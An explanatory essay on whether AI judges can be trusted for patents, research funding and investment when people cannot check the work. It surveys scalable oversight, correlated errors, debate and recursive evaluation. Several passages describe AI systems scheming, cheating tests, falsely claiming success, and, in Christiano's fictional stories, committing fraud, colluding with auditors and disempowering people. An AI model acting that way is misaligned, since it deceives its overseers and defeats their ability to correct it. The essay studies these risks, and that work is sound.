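# Can AI systems be trusted to judge inventions, research and investments that people cannot check?

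## What it means to trust a judge whose errors no one can check

An AI judge is an AI system whose verdict or score on a piece of work decides an outcome, such as whether a journal publishes a paper, a patent office grants a patent, a funder pays for a project or an investor buys a stake. Most people who act on such a verdict never examine the work. They rely on a quality signal, which is a score, rating, review or audit that stands in for their own checking. People relied on quality signals long before AI, but somebody with enough time and training could usually check the work itself. Such checks become rarer as AI systems produce more research, code and designs than people can read, and they may become impossible where the work is too hard for any person to follow.

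### How people check work today

A US patent examiner searches earlier patents and technical literature (the "prior art") and decides whether an invention is eligible for a patent, new, not obvious and clearly described. According to *Intellectual Property*, a 2025 report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, 8,944 examiners faced about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024. The patent office might give an examiner 16.6 hours for an application on a fishing lure and 27.7 hours for one on satellite communication. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, put the average at 19 hours. They add that an application is presumed to meet the requirements, so an examiner who runs short of time may approve an application that should be rejected.

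The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office seldom asks for a working model of an invention, though it may do so when an applicant claims perpetual motion, according to the guidance in USPTO.report's *Models Exhibits and Specimens*. People find out later whether the invention works, through the maker's own trials, a regulator's tests or use. Even the paperwork is slow. Squires (2026), the office's director, told Congress in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* that the wait averaged 22.2 months for a first response and 27.9 months in total.

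Testing the examiner's verdict takes even longer, and for most patents it never happens. By the patent office's own figures for 2023, 84% of patents met all four legal requirements. GAO also cites a study in which courts found about 40% of litigated patents invalid. The two numbers don't contradict each other, since litigated patents are an unusual minority, but they leave the true error rate very uncertain. The office's reviews of individual examiners don't resolve this uncertainty either, because an examiner can get a passing quality score even when every piece of work reviewed contains an error.

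In research, an editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who comment on it, usually over some months and without rerunning anything. Replication, in which other scientists test the finding on new data, is a stronger check, but it can take years and most findings never get it. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) describes strain on both checks. Between 2013 and 2016, the rates at which reviewers accepted and completed reviews fell below 50%. When a large project repeated published psychology studies, 36% replicated if success meant a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original, but 68% did if the replicators pooled the old and new data and tested the combined data. So even with a replication, scientists must decide what counts as success before they can say whether the finding held up.

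Investors can check their judgments against audits, prices and returns. An auditor examines a sample of a company's records, normally once a year, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair, but not on whether the company is worth buying. A share price changes by the second, but it reflects only the combined opinions of everyone who trades. Returns show whether a judgment was right, after a few months for a forecast of next quarter's earnings and after a decade or so for a stake in a young drug company.

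All of these arrangements pair a quick verdict with slow outcome evidence, which is a later result, such as a replication, a working product or a return, that shows whether the verdict was right. They rely heavily on this later evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to drop it. They argue that repeated testing corrects such expert errors well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields like psychology.

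Quick review adds nothing when the reviewer cannot follow the work. The reviewer can only approve or reject it on other grounds, such as the author's reputation or an AI judge's score. Only outcome evidence can then reveal mistakes, and if that evidence takes ten years to arrive, a systematic error can affect where money goes throughout that time.

### Too expensive, cheap once found, or out of reach

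"No one can check" covers situations that call for different remedies. In the mildest case, people could check the work but lack the resources to do it often. A statistician could reanalyse the raw data behind any one clinical trial, but not behind every trial. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of what goes wrong when developers train AI on people's ratings, classes mistakes caused by limited time, attention or care as "tractable". The obvious remedy is to check a random sample thoroughly and infer the error rate for the rest.

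Other answers are hard to find but easy to check. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof largely on its own over 11 days in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small, well-understood program can verify each step of a Lean proof, so nobody needs to trust the system that wrote it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove.

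An AI judge's verdict on an invention or paper is often much easier to check when it is a rejection for a stated reason than when it is an approval. This is unfortunate because money is released on the basis of approvals. If the judge reports that a 1994 patent already describes the invention, an examiner can read that patent, but if it reports that no such document exists, the examiner has nothing to read. Similarly, a reviewer's report of a specific error in a proof is easier to check than a report that the proof has no errors.

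Some work cannot be checked by any person, only by later outcomes or other machines. The *Open Problems* survey calls this limit "fundamental" because people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time. Bowkis and colleagues describe "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They contrast these with "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Deciding what a body of evidence implies, or which line of research deserves the next ten years of funding, is a fuzzy task. Asking other machines helps only to the extent that their errors differ from the first machine's. If they make mistakes on the same items, known as correlated errors, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

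Work can also move towards this last situation without getting harder. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code and receiving fewer human review comments per line. They also quote a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher who says staff have "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one produced (Astra is an OpenAI model). One person's remark is weak evidence, and the fall in comments might partly reflect cleaner code. Still, while an organisation isn't reading its AI's work, it is in much the same position as if it couldn't understand it.

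### Judges that err, lean or deceive

Saying that a judge is wrong presupposes a ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the judge. A judge can be wrong in several ways, and what a user can do about an error depends on which kind it is.

A judge that makes random errors might pass a flawed paper today and fail it tomorrow, so a user can reduce the damage by asking several times and taking the majority verdict. A biased judge makes the same mistake on the same kind of work each time, for instance by scoring proposals too highly when they use fashionable methods. Asking it again repeats the mistake and makes the verdict look better supported. To find the bias, someone has to compare the judge's verdicts with ground truth on the kind of work that triggers it.

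A deceptive judge gives misleading verdicts to serve an aim of its own. Bowkis and colleagues call an AI agent "scheming" if it "covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective". Such a judge might behave well on any test it recognised as a test, so a good test record would be weaker evidence of reliability than it is for a judge that is only biased. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside, however, and argue that undetected systematic error is enough to produce confident and badly wrong conclusions. That seems the right place to start, because a funder who backs the wrong projects loses as much money through a judge's innocent bias as through its lies.

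### Scalable oversight

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. The phrase goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which used it for cases where proper evaluation takes too long to do often (the abstract uses "scalable supervision"). Its example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would please someone who spent a few hours inspecting it, but nobody can spend those hours on every training run. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess. In this example, someone knows how to evaluate the work properly but can't do it often enough.

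Six years later the emphasis had moved, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. No such systems existed yet, so the paper proposed studying tasks that specialists can do but that neither unaided laypeople nor the AI of the day could. The laypeople stand in for the outmatched overseer, and the specialists supply the ground truth. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "scalable oversight" to cover techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones. The *Scalable Oversight* page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, uses the term more loosely still, to include AIs that supervise each other.

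The drift in the meaning of "scalable oversight" matters because a method that saves an expert's time may not help when there is no expert. The sense that best fits AI judges is methods that let a weaker overseer reliably evaluate a more capable system's work. The main proposals are debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and recursive evaluation, in which AI systems help to judge parts of a task in layers that end in human judgement.

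An AI judge on its own is cheaper and cruder than the more elaborate oversight protocols. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends AI judges because human oversight costs too much to apply to every action of a powerful system. It concedes that cheap judges will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using the more elaborate protocols in production.

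### A thousand proposals

A small calculation shows why a judge's error rate matters so much and is so hard to see. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are sound, and its AI judge passes 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones. An unsound proposal that passes is a false positive (when a reviewer reports an error that isn't there, that is a false alarm). A stricter judge might also pass 90% of the sound proposals but only 2% of the unsound ones.

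| | Lax judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals passed (of 50) | 45 | 45 |
| Unsound proposals passed (of 950) | 95 | 19 |
| Total passed | 140 | 64 |
| Share of passed proposals that are sound | 32% | 70% |

The lax judge gets 900 of the 1,000 verdicts right, yet two thirds of the proposals it approves are unsound. Unsound proposals outnumber sound ones by nineteen to one, so wrongly approving even a small share of them is enough to outnumber the sound proposals it approves. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a judge that rejected everything would score 95%.

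A funder who can't check the proposals sees only the totals. A total of 140 approvals could come from the lax judge and a pool with 50 sound proposals. It could equally come from the strict judge and a pool with about 136 sound ones, in which case some 88% of the approved proposals would be sound. The funder doesn't know how many sound proposals it received, so it can't tell from the count which case it is in. Running both judges on the same pool wouldn't resolve this either. The lax judge would pass 76 more proposals than the strict one, but those 76 might be unsound proposals that the lax judge let through or sound ones that the strict judge rejected.

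Knowing the right answer in even a few cases would help a lot. If experts could properly examine 20 approved proposals from each judge, they would expect to find about 6 sound ones from the lax judge and 14 from the strict one. Without experts, the funder must wait for results, which come only from the projects it funded. The five sound proposals that each judge rejected may never produce any evidence.

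### What "trusted" means

From here on, a trusted judge is one whose error rates on the work at hand are known and hold when authors adapt to the judge. This is stricter than everyday usage, where trust can mean little more than a good reputation. Amodei and colleagues asked for something similar in 2016. They warned that a safety check that depends on a trained system may fail silently when real cases differ from the training data, and they wanted "statistical assurances about how often" such failures would happen.

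The words "on the work at hand" rule out the common shortcut of applying an error rate from one kind of work to another. A judge's error rate on published psychology papers may not carry over to unpublished chemistry, or even to another question about the same papers. Lee discusses a model that learned to predict whether a replication team would call its own replication a success, as teams did in 39% of the training studies. Nobody should expect it to predict success on the pooled-data measure, which put the success rate at 68%.

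It is harder for a judge to stay reliable once people adapt to it. When money depends on its verdicts, applicants learn what wins approval, and developers may train AI systems directly on that approval. Both kinds of optimisation favour errors the judge misses. Suppose the strict judge really did pass only 2% of unsound proposals when its makers tested it, but the rate rises to 10% after applicants have had a year of practice. Approvals rise from 64 to 140, and the share that are sound falls from 70% to 32%. The funder sees more than twice as many approvals and may well conclude that the proposals have improved.

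Human judges don't meet this standard either, as the patent figures show, and it would be unfair to demand perfection only of machines. Under the definition, a judge's error rates can be high but must be known, so that a funder can decide how much to rely on its verdicts. When checking is possible but expensive, a funder can estimate those rates by paying to have a sample of verdicts checked. When no person can check the verdicts, the funder has to estimate the rates from easier work with known answers or older work with known outcomes, and assume that the judge errs no more often on the current work.

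## Arguments that an AI judge's errors will stay hidden

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, make the most detailed case that an AI judge's mistakes may stay hidden from people who can't check its verdicts. They write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One leading proposal is to hand more and more of this research to AI agents, which would then supply the evidence that the next generation of agents is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this evidence could be convincing but badly wrong, even without any deception. Late in the process, they write, the human researchers would be in a position "analogous to a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant", so much of their argument also applies to real funding bodies.

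### From flawed feedback to hidden errors

The argument starts with fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as combining many findings into one estimate of risk. Developers train AI agents partly on human approval, so if people consistently approve of wrong answers on these tasks, the agents learn to give those answers. More feedback of the same kind reinforces the errors.

Human researchers get such tasks wrong too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is optimisation pressure, since training on approval favours the errors that reviewers miss. An agent could therefore make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of them escape review. This can also happen when the reviewer is an AI. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators, reports that developers already use AI judges' verdicts as training rewards and to filter training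 data.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model taking it recognize the test. Anyone could fix this in seconds, but a reviewer used to human colleagues might never think to look at the file name. Reviewers may be unable to catch other errors at all, because the agent's argument relies on concepts that people don't have or on patterns learned from more data than anyone could read.

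More papers make these problems worse, because reviewers have less time for each one. If agents also invent the measures they use to score their own progress, a flaw in one measure spreads to every later study that optimises for that measure.

Most of this is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues cite signs of the problem in current systems, including false but persuasive mathematical proofs and two figures from the developers' own tests. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that AI systems often misreport their success, but they include only the misreporting that people caught. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today.

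### How much of a top score is error

Errors can collect among the winners even if nobody trains on the judge's scores or tries to please it. Suppose an AI judge scores 1,000 proposals, and each score is the proposal's true value plus an independent error. True values average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Errors average zero, also with a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a bell curve. The variance of the scores is then 100 + 100 = 200, half of it from error. For a proposal with score S, the best estimate of its true value is

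100 + (S − 100) × 100/(100 + 100).

So half of any excess over the average score is error. The highest of the 1,000 scores will typically be about 146, but the proposal that earned it is worth about 123, and the other 23 points are error. With only ten proposals, the top score would be about 122 and would include 11 points of error. Judging more proposals finds a better winner, but the judge also overrates that winner by more. A less accurate judge would make error a larger share of the excess. If its errors had twice the standard deviation, they would account for 80% of it.

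The funder still gains by picking the winner, which is worth 23 points more than an average proposal. If the funder knew both variances, it could discount every score and be right on average. But it needs ground truth to estimate those variances, and last year's discount will be too small once applicants have adapted to the judge.

### Ten judges that share their mistakes

Asking several judges and averaging their scores seems an obvious remedy. If n judges have errors of equal size, and the errors of each pair correlate at r, their average carries as much information as

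n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Hiring more judges hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is two in this case.

The main danger is that a user assumes the ten judges' errors are independent. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points when the errors are independent, but 7.4 points when they have a correlation of 0.5. If a proposal only just deserves funding, the average score of independent judges would be at least 10 points above the bar less than 0.1% of the time, but that of the correlated judges would be that high about 9% of the time. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the correlation between real AI models' errors has to be measured.

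Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about papers. In their example, an agent produces ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If reviewers treat the papers as independent, scheming looks unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten fails. People can easily spot some shared assumptions, such as a common technique, but others may go unnoticed until a new AI capability invalidates every paper that assumed AI lacked it. Papers can also be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated, which the simple formula above doesn't capture. A reviewer could ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

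### What carries over to inventions and investments

Most of these premises concern how developers build AI systems and how people use them, so they also apply outside alignment research. Applicants for patents, grants and investment gain from approval, and with AI help they can try hundreds of drafts on a judge similar to the one they expect to face. A large increase in applications leaves less time to review each one, whatever the subject. Correlated errors may be a bigger problem in investment than in alignment research, because rival funds that license the same few models could all overrate the same companies.

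The premise about flawed human judgement applies only partly here. Whether a battery still holds its charge after 1,000 cycles is a clear-cut question, because a laboratory can run the cycles. Whether the battery was an obvious step beyond earlier patents is less clear-cut, and whether customers will want it in 2036 is even less so. An inventor can often settle the main question on a test bench, but an investor's decision about a young company may rest mostly on the less clear-cut questions.

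The premise about learning from mistakes applies least well outside alignment. Bowkis and colleagues grant that in most fields, later research and real-world results expose the errors that reviewers miss. They think alignment is different because the first visible sign of an error could be a catastrophe. A fund that backs a worthless drug company, by contrast, loses its stake and can change its methods. For inventions and investments, the argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that errors can stay hidden until the outcomes arrive. They could stay hidden longer only if something also distorted the outcomes.

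### When each correction rewards better hiding

In a fictional story from 2021, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how an AI judge's errors might stay hidden. In the story, AI systems run factories, design products and invest in companies, using complicated forecasts and AI-written audits. At first people can understand what is happening. Later they can't assess a factory design or an argument for an investment, so they judge by results: shareholders get their money, products sell and account balances rise.

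Then some of the results turn out to be fake. The narrator tries to withdraw his money and discovers that his AI adviser put it into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and its excellent quarterly report doesn't match any actual revenue. People respond sensibly by training advisers with a large penalty for any fraud that eventually comes out. When audited figures prove wrong, they replace them with the corrected ones and penalise the error. They also audit the auditors and install more sensors.

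Each correction works, but it relies on someone discovering the fraud, so the penalties don't make undetectable fraud any less profitable. Meanwhile, the economy grows too complex for people to follow, and machines build the sensors and keep the books. The system eventually rewards whatever ensures that there are "never any reports of trouble". People who investigate a suspicion can turn to AI auditors that report no problem, or to more sceptical ones that always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. Neither kind is useful, because each gives the same answer whatever the facts. The story ends with machines seizing the sensors and killing or disempowering people, well after the audits have stopped being informative.

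Christiano had sketched the investor's position two years earlier in *What failure looks like*, which contrasts wealth on paper with effective control over resources. In his scenario, investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to change the world, their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. People improve their measures of success for a while, until this becomes too hard for human reasoning.

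These stories describe a mechanism but are not evidence that it will happen. Christiano wrote that the 2021 story made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and put it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He also thought it likely that everything would be a mess much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud, in which case people would at least see the errors. The mechanism also requires hidden fraud to be easier than honest profit, which depends on what investors measure. The Ponzi scheme came to light through cash withdrawals, which are far harder for an AI system to fake than valuations. Investors who occasionally insist on being paid in cash therefore have a check that doesn't depend on an auditor, but most holders of a ten-year stake in an unlisted company don't.

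### How little a judge saves in ground truth

A funder might have the AI judge score everything and have experts check a small sample to correct its bias. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most developers who use AI judges to evaluate language models instead treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes such as asking the judge several times. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved how much expert work can be saved by combining an AI judge with a small expert-checked sample.

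In their setting, an AI system produces answers that are each right or wrong, and someone wants to know what share is right. The judge scores a large number of answers cheaply, and experts label a small random sample. The sample shows how far the judge's scores are off on average, and subtracting that difference gives an estimate that is right on average however biased the judge is. The benefit is equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most

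1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. No other unbiased method that uses the same random samples can do better, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

By the main theorem, if a judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it judges, ρ² is at most one half, so the multiplier is at most two. An estimate that needs 1,000 expert labels without the judge therefore needs at least 500 with it.

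For example, suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the judge makes 10 mistakes in judging the 100. If it catches every wrong answer, all its mistakes are rejections of right answers, so half of its 20 rejections are mistaken and the multiplier is 1.8. If it misses five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, the multiplier drops to about 1.25.

The formula also applies to the funder with 1,000 proposals, 50 of them sound. The lax judge makes 100 mistakes, twice the number of sound proposals, and would save only about 25% of the expert checks needed to estimate how many are sound. The strict judge makes 24 mistakes and would save about 60%.

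An AI judge used without expert labels can rank the best model last. Suppose several models answer a set of yes/no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers contradicts the judge, so the best model receives the lowest score. Real cases are less regular. When Dorner and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3 70B to grade the ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scrambled their order although it answered 79% of the questions correctly itself. A judge could similarly mark down a paper for correcting a mistaken belief that the judge shares with most of the paper's field. A high rate of agreement with experts doesn't rule this out, since a judge that agrees with them 85% of the time could still overstate or understate a system's score by up to 15 percentage points.

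In the experiments with yes/no verdicts, the multiplier stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. These models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models people use.

The ceiling of two assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the work. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the system it judges, the ceiling rises to 20. This could happen when a judge checks whether a cited patent really describes an invention, but it seems much less likely when a judge ranks research programmes. Choosing carefully what to label can also help. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes a way to check that an updated model is no worse than the old one by buying labels only where the two disagree. A judge can suggest which disagreements to label first, and a bad judge wastes money but can't invalidate the result. However, the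 method only tests whether the update made the model worse. When both versions make the same mistake, they agree, so nobody buys a label and the mistake stays hidden.

All of these ways to use fewer labels still require experts to supply some correct ones, so halving the number needed doesn't help if no one can check the work.

### Replies from the history of science

Scientists have often reached truths that nobody could verify at first. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge this and list quantum mechanics, general relativity and the standard model of particle physics among the products of a process in which individual judgement was often poor. Physicists discarded the aether without any reviewer who knew the right answer in advance, so perhaps AI judges don't need one either.

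This is a good reply where experiments can eventually settle the matter. It is weaker in fields like psychology, because such experiments, rather than reviewers' approval, made physics reliable. Much scientific progress has also relied on people who cared about the answer and reported what they found, and nobody knows whether AI systems trained for approval will do the same.

Investors can also use outcomes to correct their errors, but only if the outcomes arrive in time to be useful. A venture fund that learns in 2036 that its 2026 AI judge overrated a certain kind of company will probably have stopped using that model years before. The lesson might still apply to the fund's current model if developers trained both models on similar data.

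Human judges also err. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss AI errors compared with human ones, and they conclude only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem applies equally to poorly instructed human raters. Human reviewers also share prejudices, as the aether example shows. AI judges may differ from human ones only in how much their errors are shared, but that degree matters. By the correlation formula, ten reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth about five independent ones, compared with 1.8 at a correlation of 0.5. An AI judge could therefore be a poor replacement for all ten reviewers even if it had a lower error rate than any one of them.

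### Carlsmith's case for starting with what can be tested

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most constructive reply in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks the answer may well be yes, because some research is much easier to evaluate than the rest. The easiest to evaluate are "number go up" tasks, in which success means improving a clear metric. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because evaluators have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But new experiments and mathematics help them decide, and people have a good record of evaluating such work. Conceptual research, such as philosophy, forecasting the distant future or overall strategy, is the hardest, because people have to rely on thinking and argument, without results that show who was right.

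Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first. Large numbers of AI systems could then run experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing which oversight methods help people reach correct answers, or studying a model's internal workings to learn when to trust it. People would use the best of these methods to evaluate conceptual work. He aims only for AI research as good as that of top human experts, which is a less demanding goal than judging superhuman work. He also expects commercial pressure to help, since companies that want AI to do biology or design products need reliable evaluation too.

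He considers failure "worryingly plausible". He notes that evaluators judge a colleague's paper partly by what they know about her, including whether she is honestly trying to get it right, and they may not know such things about an AI system. Experiments on oversight are also harder to run in fields such as philosophy, where ground truth is scarce.

A LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* questions the division between empirical and conceptual research. The commenter argues that empirical researchers sometimes do not measure what they think they are measuring, and that finding this out takes conceptual work. If so, an AI judge that is reliable on experimental technique could still approve a careful study of the wrong thing. The objection is weaker for many inventions, because a buyer who tests the finished device directly measures what she cares about. It applies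 fully to a funder who must decide whether a promising result in mice, or in a small model, is evidence about the case that matters.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train a judge on tasks that people can check, they can't confirm that its skill carries over to tasks that people can't check without evaluating those harder tasks. They suggest testing the judge on research problems that people solved after its training data ends, so that the experimenters know the answers and the judge doesn't. This would measure the judge's error rate on fuzzy questions, but only on those that people eventually answered.

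## What has been proved about debate and recursive evaluation

Debate is meant to expose hidden errors by rewarding a second AI system for finding them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Researchers have since proved several theorems about when a weak judge can rely on the outcome of a debate. Each theorem has conditions, some of which are hard to meet outside mathematics.

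### The debate game

Two AI systems receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who "said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, and developers train both to win by having them play many such games. If telling the truth is the best way to win, users can later take the trained system's answer without holding a debate.

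Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures, because the debaters use their limited turns on their strongest replies. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, since she has in effect admitted that Bali beats Alaska. A debate therefore follows one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, and the judge only has to assess the point where the debaters run out of replies.

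Debate works only if "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. Their theorem applies when both debaters play perfectly and the judge gets the last step right.

### From NP to PSPACE

To find out which questions the game can settle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions that such a program can answer alone form the class P. If a single adviser gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also settle questions in NP, where every true "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. Whether a thousand deliveries fit into one day's schedule is in NP, because the adviser can produce a schedule. If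 no schedule works, there may be no short way to prove it. A patent examiner has the same problem with an AI judge's report that no earlier document describes an invention.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. PSPACE contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved it.

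Adding an opponent extends the questions a judge can settle from NP to PSPACE. With one adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a statement by Alice that passes my check?" When Bob can reply, the question becomes "Is there a statement by Alice that passes my check whatever Bob replies?" Each further round adds another "is there" or "whatever". By a standard theorem, any PSPACE question can be rewritten in this form, with a manageable number of rounds and a fast check at the end. Alice can win whatever Bob replies if the true answer is yes, and Bob can win whatever Alice says if it is no. If both play perfectly, the judge therefore gets the right answer by running only the final check.

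Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^100, a range of about 10^30 numbers. She must also say how many are in the lower half, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob picks a half with a false count. Alice then splits that half, and after 100 rounds one number is left. The judge does about 100 subtractions in total and tests whether that number is prime. But Bob needs to know the true counts to choose the right half each time, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

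A single adviser can also enable the judge to decide any problem in PSPACE if the judge asks randomly chosen questions, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. His method turns the problem into algebra, so it suits exact computations but not arguments whose steps depend on judgement. Debate doesn't need the algebra, which makes it more promising for work like valuing companies. Irving and colleagues still describe the complexity results only as analogies, since no real AI system will solve every problem in PSPACE.

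### A valuation that rests on 10,000 claims

Suppose Alice says a firm is worth $2 billion and supports this with ten sub-claims about its sales, its patents and so on. Each sub-claim rests on ten more, so after four levels there are 10,000 claims at the bottom, about details such as the terms of one contract or the result of one laboratory test. Assume for now that the valuation is right only if all 10,000 are true.

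Nobody has time to check 10,000 claims, so Bob disputes one of the ten at the first level. Alice shows the ten claims beneath it, and Bob disputes one of those. They continue until Bob has made four choices, and the judge checks only the bottom-level claim he disputed last. The judge has seen 40 of the 11,110 supporting claims. At each of the four levels, the judge must also confirm that the ten claims would establish the claim above them.

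If exactly one bottom claim is false, a random check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, but Bob will find it every time if he knows where it is. If the valuation is right, Alice will pass any check, because every path ends at a true claim.

Suppose that all 10,000 bottom claims are true, but the judge would reject ten of them. A random check would find one of these only 0.1% of the time, so the judge looks 99.9% accurate. But Bob chooses the path, so if he knows about just one of the ten, he can lead the judge there and defeat a correct valuation every time. A dishonest Alice has a similar power because she writes the claims and can put her one falsehood where the judge will accept it.

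The judge's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often the debate goes wrong. If the judge had an independent 0.1% chance of misjudging each claim, only about one tree in 22,000 would contain no misjudged claims. For 95% of trees to contain none, the judge could misjudge only about one claim in 195,000, a much stricter standard than people normally set for expert reviewers.

A judge can choose what to check at random to avoid being misled. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) prove guarantees for such checks in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, with a single AI adviser and a human checker who can make mistakes. Suppose each check exposes a false claim half the time and the checker errs once in 100 checks. If a claim must pass ten checks, a false one gets through about 0.1% of the time and a true one about 90% of the time. Requiring 100 passes would reject most true claims,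 because each extra check is another chance for the checker to make a mistake.

The guarantee depends on how likely each check is to expose a fault. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule with J requirements, where one random check catches a conflict with probability at least 1/J. In the valuation tree, J is 10,000, so the checks are nearly useless against a single false claim. Random checks can't be steered, but they miss rare faults. A debater can find those faults but can also find the judge's rare mistakes, so a funder with enough money might sensibly use both random checks and debate.

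### Building evaluation in layers

Iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in 2018, works through the parts of a problem instead of following one path. It starts with an AI assistant that can answer only easy questions. Given a harder question, a person splits it into parts, puts each part to a copy of the assistant and combines the answers. This is slow, so developers train a new assistant to predict what the person and the old assistants would have concluded together. The person then uses the new assistant on harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes debate as closely related to amplification and to "factored cognition", in which a person divides a task into subtasks small enough to solve in a manageable time.

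Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies this idea to evaluation. A reward model is an AI system that learns to predict how people would rate a piece of work, and developers use its ratings to train other systems. Suppose people want to train an AI system to design batteries but can't assess the designs unaided. They first train helpers for narrower jobs that they can assess, such as estimating manufacturing costs or predicting how hot a cell will get. They then use these helpers to rate whole designs, and a reward model learns from their ratings. The battery designer can then help people evaluate something bigger, such as a plan for an electric aircraft. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe both methods as splitting hard evaluation problems into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine.

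How sub-answers combine can matter more than how often each one is wrong. Suppose an assistant gets each bottom claim in the valuation tree wrong 0.1% of the time, independently. If one wrong sub-answer spoils the answer above it, the error rate rises to 1% one level up, then to about 10% and 63%, and the valuation at the top is almost certain to be wrong. If an answer instead stays right as long as at least six of its ten sub-answers are right, errors at the bottom almost never reach the next level.

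Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one trained helper answers every question of its kind. If the helper that predicts heat overlooks a certain fault, it will overlook that fault in every design. People who rely on it will then reward faulty designs, and the battery designer will learn to produce them. When the designer later helps to judge aircraft, the fault will be two layers down, and nobody will be checking for it there.

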